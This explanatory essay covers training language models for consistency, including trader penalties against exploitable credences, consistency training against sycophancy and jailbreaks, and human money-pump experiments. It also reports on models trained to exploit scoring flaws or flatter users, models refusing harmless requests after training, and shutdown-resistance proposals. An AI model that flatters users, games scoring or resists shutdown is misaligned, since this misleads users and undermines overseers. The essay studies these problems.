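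Andrews adds a third penalty, for a model whose beliefs and preferences each make sense but don't fit together. It tests whether one probability assignment and one utility function can explain a set of investments.

He advises giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and testing consistency only within that role. A model that plays a cautious investor and then a bold one should probably choose different portfolios. Within a role, however, he would penalize any conflict caused by rewording a problem or reordering its words. These conflicts could matter a great deal, since Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt can make credences about ten times as exploitable.

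### Training against a trader

Andrews doesn't train a model with his penalties, but Dragonevskiy did so with simple versions of the one for credences. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters. One group of runs learned only to answer factual questions correctly. Another got the same training plus two penalties:

|p(claim) + p(opposite) − 1|/2 and |p(claim, first format) − p(claim, second format)|/2

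Each is the profit that the best trader could guarantee per unit of total stake. The program calculated the best trades directly, so training didn't depend on an opponent finding them.

In the first experiment, the penalties reduced exploitability on negations from 0.331 to 0.003, but two of the four runs collapsed. The model could avoid the penalties by giving every claim a credence of 0.5, or by being confident in answers that were consistent with each other but often false. The collapsed runs did no better than chance on questions that required chaining comparisons.

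Dragonevskiy then added an *anchor*, the Brier term 0.5 × (p − t)², where t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. This term penalizes a credence of 0.5 by 0.125 on any claim the developer knows to be true or false. Claims about fictional things had no anchor, since 0.5 is a reasonable credence for them. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and anchor | Facts, anchor and trader |
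|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability on negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | not given | 84.8% |

The anchor alone more than halved exploitability on negations but didn't reduce the profit between formats, perhaps because it didn't require the model's mistakes in the two formats to match. Adding the trader reduced both kinds of exploitability without lowering accuracy on facts. Eight of the ten runs were stable, the number Dragonevskiy had required in advance.

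Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but no more consistent. *Transitivity* requires, for example, that if one mountain is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, then the first is higher than the third. The model's exploitability on transitivity rose from 0.004 to 0.020 with training on facts alone. With the anchor and trader it fell to 0.0015, although the trader had never bet on such chains of comparisons.

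The results were similar for Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Profit between formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy on facts was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% for the model trained on facts alone. Most of the improvement carried over when Dragonevskiy changed the wording of the negations. Exploitability with the new wording was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the facts-only model. It was less than 0.00001 with the wording used in training, so some of the improvement was specific to that wording.

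A model with seven billion parameters was harder to train. The penalties removed nearly all exploitability on negations, but one of four runs collapsed on facts, and the group as a whole failed Dragonevskiy's criteria for accuracy and stability. In a follow-up, two runs used a weaker trader penalty and two used a stronger anchor. None of them collapsed, but with so few runs, both fixes are tentative.

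Developers can also adjust the answers without training, by moving each set of credences to the nearest coherent set. Dragonevskiy tried this on the original 1.5B model. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for claims and their opposites. It fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of paraphrases, because making two answers agree can pull a correct one towards an incorrect one.

### A trader that has to find the trades

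The experiments so far specified which claims Dragonevskiy's program should compare. A further experiment replaced the exact trader with a small neural network that divided its money among eight possible trades. Four of the trades paired related claims. The other four were decoys that could never guarantee a profit, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated one.

The network received the prices and some surface features, such as negation words and how much the two claims overlapped, but no labels showing which trades were genuine. It put about half its money on the genuine trades at first and 75% by the end. The language model became about as consistent as it had with the exact trader and got 83.6% of new facts right. Its accuracy on chained comparisons was lower and more variable, averaging 73.5%.

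A learned trader like this can fail to profit even when the model is incoherent, just as KataGo could beat its old attackers and still be vulnerable to new ones. The network also learned from profits that Dragonevskiy's program calculated using known relations between the claims. It would be harder to reward a trader for finding contradictions in ordinary conversation, where nobody has listed those relations.

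### Copying the answer to a plain prompt

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that needs no trader. A model may answer a factual question correctly but change its answer when the user suggests a wrong one, which is an example of *sycophancy*. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when the user hides the same request in a story, which is a *jailbreak*. In both cases, the model answers the plain prompt better than the one with added text.

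The method, which Chua and colleagues had introduced to reduce bias, has two steps:

1. The model answers the plain prompt.
2. Training makes the model more likely to give that same answer to the prompt with the added text.

Each term in the resulting loss contains only one prompt, as in ordinary supervised training. Its target is the model's own answer to a different prompt, so the term still compares the two answers. Developers can therefore correct an inconsistency between prompts without a loss term that contains both, as long as they have decided which answer the other should match.

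A symmetric penalty doesn't specify which answer should change to match the other. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of p = 0.9 on the plain prompt and q = 0.4 after a misleading suggestion. A penalty of (p − q)² pushes the two probabilities towards each other equally hard. If they move at the same rate, they meet at 0.65, so the model gets worse at the plain question. Training the model to copy its answer from the plain prompt raises only the second probability, towards 0.9.

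For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only cases where the model had refused the plain request and complied with the disguised one. On one set of harmful requests, training reduced the jailbreak success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. The researchers expect that adding such requests to the training would fix this.

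They also trained the model's internal activations (the numbers it calculates while reading a prompt) to match between the two prompts. This worked about as well as the first method against sycophancy but less well against jailbreaks. Across two benchmarks, 38.1% of jailbreaks still succeeded, compared with 5.7% with the first method. But the model answered 88.3% of harmless requests, compared with 75.5% with the first.

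### Rewarding a pair of answers

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many such methods are versions of one general objective. Developers choose a function φ (phi) that scores answers to related prompts together, for example 0 if two answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training then tries to raise the average score. For two prompts x₁ and x₂ with answers y₁ and y₂, the policy gradient is

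E[φ × (∇log p_θ(y₁|x₁) + ∇log p_θ(y₂|x₂))]

One score now multiplies the terms for both answers, as if the two separate conversations were a single episode.

Pres and colleagues describe two other approaches. Software can discard inconsistent answers when people use the model, or developers can generate many answers and train the model only on the consistent ones. They warn that a model might avoid contradictions by giving vague or overcautious answers, so they recommend keeping the ordinary training objective as well.

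*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the idea to a model's descriptions of its own behaviour. The score is high when the model's stated rule correctly predicts what it does. If the stated rule is to refuse a request but the model complies, training can either make the model refuse or change the stated rule to match. Both changes remove the inconsistency, but if the request is harmful, only the first makes the model safer.

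Developers could use a similar reward to target preference cycles directly. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues, who built money pumps against language models and then corrected the models' outputs, but he doesn't cite a training run that penalized a language model for cyclic preferences. His closest example of training on choices is a forecasting model that predicted consumers' purchases better after training on consistent artificial data.

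Suppose the three choices between A, B and C appear in separate prompts, and developers subtract 1 from the reward whenever the answers form a cycle. If the model chooses A over B with probability a, B over C with probability b, and C over A with probability c, the chance of a cycle is

abc + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

For Goldstein's model, where all three probabilities are 0.6, the probability of a cycle is 28%. Its derivative with respect to a is b + c − 1 = 0.2, and the other two derivatives are the same, so training lowers all three probabilities together. When they reach 0.5, the derivatives are zero. The model then makes every choice at random, and its choices still form a cycle 25% of the time.

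Small differences between the preferences can prevent this. If the probabilities start at 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, the derivatives are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, so the weakest preference falls fastest. The model can then learn to choose A over both B and C, which makes a cycle impossible. The penalty contains no information about which option is best, so the model favors A only because of its initial preferences.

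### Deciding which answers should agree

Before training, the developer has to decide which prompts are equivalent, such as the formal and informal questions about the herb. Dragonevskiy accepts that the rule against different prices applies only between prompts that the developer has declared to have the same meaning.

Pres and colleagues reply to a similar objection that recognizing a contradiction is often easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can do much of the checking. That helps once the prompts are paired, but choosing the pairs can require a value judgment. Their example is a model that serves groups with different principles. It should treat members of the same group alike, but it may need to answer the same question differently for another group.

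A mistaken pairing can teach a model to ignore something important. Irpan and colleagues raise this risk for their own method, since a model that learns to disregard misleading text might also disregard useful details. They found little sign of this but say their tests weren't exhaustive.

Even with the right pairs, the penalty may have to compete with inconsistent labels. People offered an average of $24 for the intact dictionary when they saw it alone and $19 when they saw both. Suppose a model trains on equal numbers of both labels with squared error, plus λ times the squared difference between its two prices. The difference that minimizes the loss is

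5/(1 + 4λ) dollars

With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when the model answers $22 and $21. A larger λ brings the prices closer together, but no finite value makes them equal. The two terms don't conflict like this when facts determine the labels, as they do for rain.

### Contradictions among many claims

Checking pairs of answers isn't enough to establish coherence. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each vote yes or no, and a model is certain that Alice and Bob disagree, that Bob and Carol disagree, and that Alice and Carol disagree. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. A trader who can bet on only two claims at a time can't guarantee a profit. But suppose a trader sells the model a share in each of the three claims for $1, and each share pays $1 if its claim is true. The trader collects $3 and pays out at most $2, so the profit is at least $1, or a third of the amount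 staked.

Dragonevskiy therefore limits traders by the number of claims they can combine. For any fixed limit, the time to check every combination grows only polynomially with the number of claims. But there are 161,700 ways to choose three claims from 100, and larger combinations soon become too numerous to check.

Checking all the claims together is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Andrews's linear program is efficient for a given list of possible outcomes, but the list can be enormous. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no events have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. In practice, developers have to test small groups of claims, and a model can pass those tests while contradicting itself across a larger group.

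### Consistent mistakes

A model can also become perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a coherent flat-earther, whom no trader can exploit through logic alone. Andrews warns that a model could pass all his tests despite having terrible beliefs and goals.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this problem on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The models had seven to seventy billion parameters, and the tests covered seven methods of consistency training. The table shows the average change in the misbehaviour rate, in percentage points, for the two methods that Irpan and colleagues used.

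| Fault trained into the model | Copying answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Agreeing with users' wrong answers | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Both methods increased sycophancy on average, although the increase from copying answers could have been due to chance. Irpan and colleagues started with models whose answers to plain prompts were mostly good. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on plain prompts, so training extended that sycophancy to more situations.

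Some of the improvements may have little to do with consistency. Africa and Mani also trained models on single answers the models had generated, without comparing or selecting among answers. This reduced exploitation of scoring flaws by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Two of the methods that did select or revise answers raised sycophancy by 4.2 and 7.8 points.

Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points across methods in Llama models that had been trained only to predict text, but hardly changed it in versions already trained on human feedback. Africa and Mani therefore recommend correcting sycophancy before consistency training and testing the model for misbehaviour again afterwards.

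## What is learned when exploitation is punished

If a training run includes money pumps and the reward counts what the model loses in them, the updates make the losing trades less likely. But the model can stop losing in several ways. It could come to rank its options consistently, learn not to accept anything worse than what it gave up, or stop trading. Each of these removes the penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't determine which one the model learns.

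### Losing a dollar without a cycle

Thornley's example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album shows how an agent can avoid a loss and keep the preferences that led to it. The agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, uses pizza toppings to explain why no utility function fits this pattern. If having no preference meant equal utility, the egg would have the same utility as the album both with and without the dollar. The dollar would then add no utility, yet the agent prefers the egg with it.

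Suppose the agent holds A+. It may swap A+ for B, and then B for A, which leaves it with the egg but without the dollar. Its preferences don't require it to make either trade. If it tosses a coin whenever it has no preference, it loses the dollar a quarter of the time.

Thornley's rule prevents this loss by forbidding the agent to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A+ for B can keep B but can't then switch to A. Its preferences stay incomplete, because it would still have no preference between B and A if it had never held A+.

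Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would conflict with its preferences only if Y were worse than X and Z were worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down X.

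The rule may need an exception for an agent that can't foresee its options. If the agent gives up A+ for the album and the album then burns, it may have to choose between A and nothing. The rule as stated forbids both, because both are worse than A+.

An agent that follows the rule can also miss a gain. Suppose it starts with A and can swap it for B and then B for A+. It hasn't turned anything down yet, so it may keep A, although two swaps would have earned it a dollar. In Sami Petersen's version, from *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the agent therefore compares whole plans. It rules out keeping A at the start because swapping twice is a better plan. Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

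Petersen calls this rule Dynamic Strong Maximality. Bradley (2015) proposed Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices by agents with incomplete preferences, in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley proves that the rule always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if no cycle in the agent's preferences contains a strict preference. The agent with the egg and the album meets this condition. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A doesn't, so the rule can leave it with nothing to choose.

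### Sticking to a plan

An agent with cyclic preferences can still avoid losses through *resolute choice*, which means making a plan and carrying it out even when it later prefers something else. In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays to keep A because it foresees that it would otherwise accept a later offer. A resolute agent would plan to refuse all three offers and would keep A for free. But it prefers C to A at the last offer, so refusing means acting against its preference. Thornley's rule never requires an agent to do that.

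Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to carry out a plan you no longer like, but training can make a model do so either way. If refusing the last offer in a money pump leads to a higher reward, the updates make refusal more likely in that context, and the model can become resolute there. It might still choose C over A when offered only those two options, in which case its preferences would remain cyclic outside the money pump.

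### Different lessons with the same score

In the egg example, let x be the probability that the model swaps A+ for B, and y the probability that it then swaps B for A. Suppose the reward falls by 1 when the model ends up with A after holding A+. The expected penalty is

x × y

The penalty is xy, where x and y are the probabilities of the two trades. Its derivative is y with respect to x and x with respect to y. Training therefore lowers both probabilities while both are above zero, but the penalty is zero once either probability reaches zero.

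| What the model learns | Expected penalty | Its preferences afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never swap A+ for B | 0 | Complete: A+ is best, and A and B are equal |
| Never swap B for A, whatever came before | 0 | Complete: A+ and B are equal, and A is worst |
| Never swap B for A after giving up A+ | 0 | Still incomplete |

The last lesson requires memory of past trades. If the model's context no longer shows that it gave up A+, it can avoid the loss only by changing how it chooses in general. A model with a poor record of its trades may therefore be more likely to end up with complete preferences.

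Critics of the rule add that complete preferences are simpler. Given a capable agent with incomplete preferences, one can usually construct an equally capable agent with complete preferences that doesn't have to keep track of what it turned down. If training favours simple solutions, it may favour the agent with complete preferences. But nobody knows whether a complete ranking is any simpler to learn for a network that already has its history in context.

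### Whether the rule completes the preferences anyway

Each time the agent turns down an option, the rule settles some of its later choices. After giving up A+, it treats B as better than A for as long as it remembers doing so. An agent that has turned down enough options might behave just like one with complete preferences.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell reach a similar conclusion by treating the agent as a committee. Suppose one member prefers the egg to the album, another prefers the album to the egg, and both want an extra dollar. If either can veto a trade, the committee will refuse to swap the egg for the album, and so miss the chance to swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. Both members would gain by agreeing in advance to make both swaps. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agreements like this complete the committee's preferences. Thornley replied that their argument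 assumes members veto trades one at a time, and that other rules avoid the loss without such agreements.

Petersen tests for a remaining gap by looking at which results the agent would accept before it has chosen anything. If it would accept either A+ or B, and would still accept either after someone adds a dollar to B, it has a gap between them. Critics answer that this only moves the completion of its preferences to the first step, since the agent behaves like any other maximizer once it has picked a plan. That is a fair point about a single long task, but the agent has the gap again when it starts a new task with no record of the old one.

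The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use such gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* explains that his proposal requires the agent to have gaps between futures in which shutdown comes at different times. If training against money pumps closed those gaps, the proposal would no longer work.

Incomplete preferences can also be costly under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Under a principle called Statewise Maximality, it may therefore take the right box. Yet each box is equally likely to hold the egg or the album, and the left one also holds a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete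 Preferences*, argue that the agent should take the left box.

An agent that picked a box at random would lose an average of 50 cents each time. A reward that counted dollars would penalize this in a single choice, without a money pump. The model could learn to take the left box while keeping its gap between the egg and the album.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Economists have run money pumps on people and then checked what those people learned. The economists used *preference reversal*, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews this research. In a typical pair, the safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each is worth about $3.85 on average.

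The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that many people chose a safe bet over a long shot but asked a higher price for the long shot. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but confirmed it. The table gives these reversals as a share of all responses.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
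|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary payoffs | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, real payoffs | 32.1% | 4.8% |
| Grether and Plott, fixed pay | 29.0% | 5.7% |
| Grether and Plott, real payoffs | 26.4% | 8.4% |

Random mistakes alone would probably not produce such lopsided results. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting too little for the odds. In a later test by Amos Tversky and colleagues, people also chose between each bet and a sum of money between the prices they had given the two bets. Only 10% of these reversals involved a cycle of choices. In 65.5%, people preferred the money to either bet, although they had priced the long shot above that sum. Most of the inconsistency was therefore between choosing and pricing, and most of it came from pricing the long shot too high.

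In the experiments with real payoffs, a wrong price could already cost people money. The experimenter drew a random offer, and participants sold the bet if the offer was at least as high as their price. If offers range evenly from $0 to $10 and someone asks $1 more than the bet is worth to them, there is a 10% chance that the offer falls between those two amounts. They then lose 50 cents on average, so the expected loss is 5 cents. Grether and Plott carried out only one of each person's 18 decisions, which cuts the expected loss to about 0.3 cents. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed the existing data and found that incentives for honest prices did make people's choices and prices more consistent. They think stable preferences with random errors can explain the remaining inconsistency.

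### Taking people's money

In 1985, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien increased the amount of money people could lose by being inconsistent. Participants chose between two bets in each of six pairs, priced all twelve bets, and later repeated both tasks. In one group, the experimenter exploited every reversal after the first run. If someone chose the safe bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5, the experimenter sold them the long shot for $5, exchanged it for the safe bet, and bought that back for $3, so the participant lost $2.

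| | Reversals per person, first run | Second run | Average price gap in a reversal, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not exploited | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Reversals became rarer and smaller. Braga concludes that exploitation made people less inconsistent, but the two groups ended with almost the same number of reversals, and the exploited group had started with more. The groups differ more clearly in how much money they could have lost, calculated by multiplying the number of reversals by their average size. Each exploited person could have lost about $7.91 in one round of trades in the first run and $2.83 in the second, a fall of 64%. In the other group, the amount fell by 37%, from $9.05 to $5.73.

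Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, isolated the money pump. People saw one pair of bets at a time, and the experimenter kept exploiting anyone who reversed until their prices matched their choice. On the first pair, those who reversed needed an average of 1.7 rounds. The table is based on the figures in Braga's review.

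| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 29 of 83 reversed | 16 of 83 | 7 of 83 |
| People already exploited | | 5 of 29 | 1 of 40 |
| People not yet exploited | | 11 of 54 | 6 of 43 |

On the second pair, people who had already lost money reversed about as often as the others, even though they were the ones who had reversed before. By the third pair, only one of the 40 people who had been through the money pump reversed, so the lesson carried over to new bets. But nobody played the bets, so participants lost nothing by changing a price to fit their choice. A habit of naming a higher price for whichever bet they had just chosen would have been enough to avoid reversals.

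### Whether the repair spreads

In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) tested whether people who had been exploited would also become consistent where nobody could exploit them. They did, even when the bets were hypothetical and the prizes were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. They stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the prices they gave for risky bets, without changing which bets they preferred.

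The change spread to bets with quite different prizes, so the participants learned more than to avoid one particular money pump. But they may have learned only to give lower prices for bets that were unlikely to win. That would correct the answers that were most often wrong, much as training on single answers does. A later experiment by Cherry and Shogren fits this reading. After being exploited, people also gave lower prices for unlikely prizes outside the reversal task, where they made no choices that their prices had to match.

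In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) doubt that we can learn much about ordinary markets from such experiments. Outside the laboratory, people meet obvious money pumps mostly in confidence tricks. They probably protect themselves with simple habits that don't require consistent preferences, such as ignoring unsolicited offers.

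Bidders in a market also lose money on only some of their errors. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to someone who bids £5 for it. If the market price is £4, they buy it and lose £1. At £6 they don't buy it, and at £2 they buy it and gain £1. Only the £4 price gives them a reason to bid less next time.

Loomes and colleagues had 175 people trade bets in repeated auctions. They compared selling prices with choices and found 49 reversals of the usual kind and 10 of the opposite kind in the first round, and 42 and 19 in the sixth. Reversals became less lopsided, but the total rose from 59 to 61. When they used buying prices, the numbers barely changed.

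People also usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, and this gap did narrow over the six rounds. The economist John List had found in 2003 that the gap was smallest among the most experienced sports card traders. But he had also found that professional card dealers made the same "more is less" error as Hsee's participants did with the dinnerware, so even years of trading may correct one inconsistency but not another.

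Repeated losses can also make people overcorrect. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that people lowered their bids after bad results. Moderate trading removed the usual preference reversal, but more trading produced the opposite one. You would expect this if each loss on a long shot lowers the price people bid for it, whether or not that price was too high.

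### From people to gradient descent

People in these experiments could work out what had happened to them. Chu and Chu's participants needed fewer than two rounds on average, and Cherry and Shogren got similar effects by describing money pumps without taking any money. Gradient descent doesn't give the model an explanation, and by the earlier estimate a small loss might have to occur about 180 times before it could be distinguished from noise. We therefore can't infer how quickly training would work from how quickly people learn.

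A closer parallel is a language model that reads about its own losses earlier in the same conversation. It might reason about them as a person would, but its parameters wouldn't change.

The human results do establish that an agent can stop losing money without changing its ranking, and that the repair can extend to new cases and still be narrow. Both could happen in a trained model too. The closest evidence from AI is mixed. Dragonevskiy's trader made a model more consistent on comparisons it had never bet on, but repaired Go programs lost to new versions of the ring attack.

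### An experiment on a trained model

To find out what a model learns from a money pump, researchers would first need to know its preferences. They could train a small open model on single choices between invented goods. It would always choose A+ over A, and would choose B about half the time against either of them. They would then divide copies of this model into three groups:

1. One group meets the full pump within an episode and loses reward when it ends with something worse than it held earlier.
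2. Another gets the same offers one per episode, so the penalty never applies.
3. The last gets penalties as often as the first, but for trades picked at random, to check whether any penalty at all makes a model refuse to trade.

The copies start out identical, which avoids a problem with List's card traders, who may already have been more consistent before they began trading. List and Millimet (2005) addressed that problem in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality* by giving some participants market experience as part of the experiment.

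After training, three tests would help to tell the possible lessons apart.

| Test | Learned to refuse trades | Learned to avoid anything worse than what it gave up | Completed its ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds A and can swap it for A+ | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Holds nothing and chooses between A and B, then between A+ and B | Picks either, both times | Picks either, both times | Has a clear favourite at least once |
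| Meets the pump again with the record of A+ deleted | Loses nothing | Can lose the dollar again | Loses nothing |

The researchers would repeat the tests with goods that never appeared in the pump, and with disguised trades, such as swaps between software libraries in a coding task. They could also ask the model for prices instead of offering it trades. If it avoided losses in trades but still priced A and A+ in a way that conflicted with its choices, it would have learned less than Cherry and colleagues' participants did.

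A second set of models could start with cyclic preferences. After training them on the pump, the researchers would offer each model a single choice between C and A, with no earlier trades in the context. A model that still chose C would have learned to stick to a plan in the pump while keeping its cyclic preferences.

With 1,000 test episodes, a loss rate of 25% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a modest improvement would be easy to detect. Variation between training runs is harder to deal with, since two runs with the same score could learn different lessons. Each group would therefore need many separately trained copies, and the researchers should report how many learned each lesson as well as the average loss.
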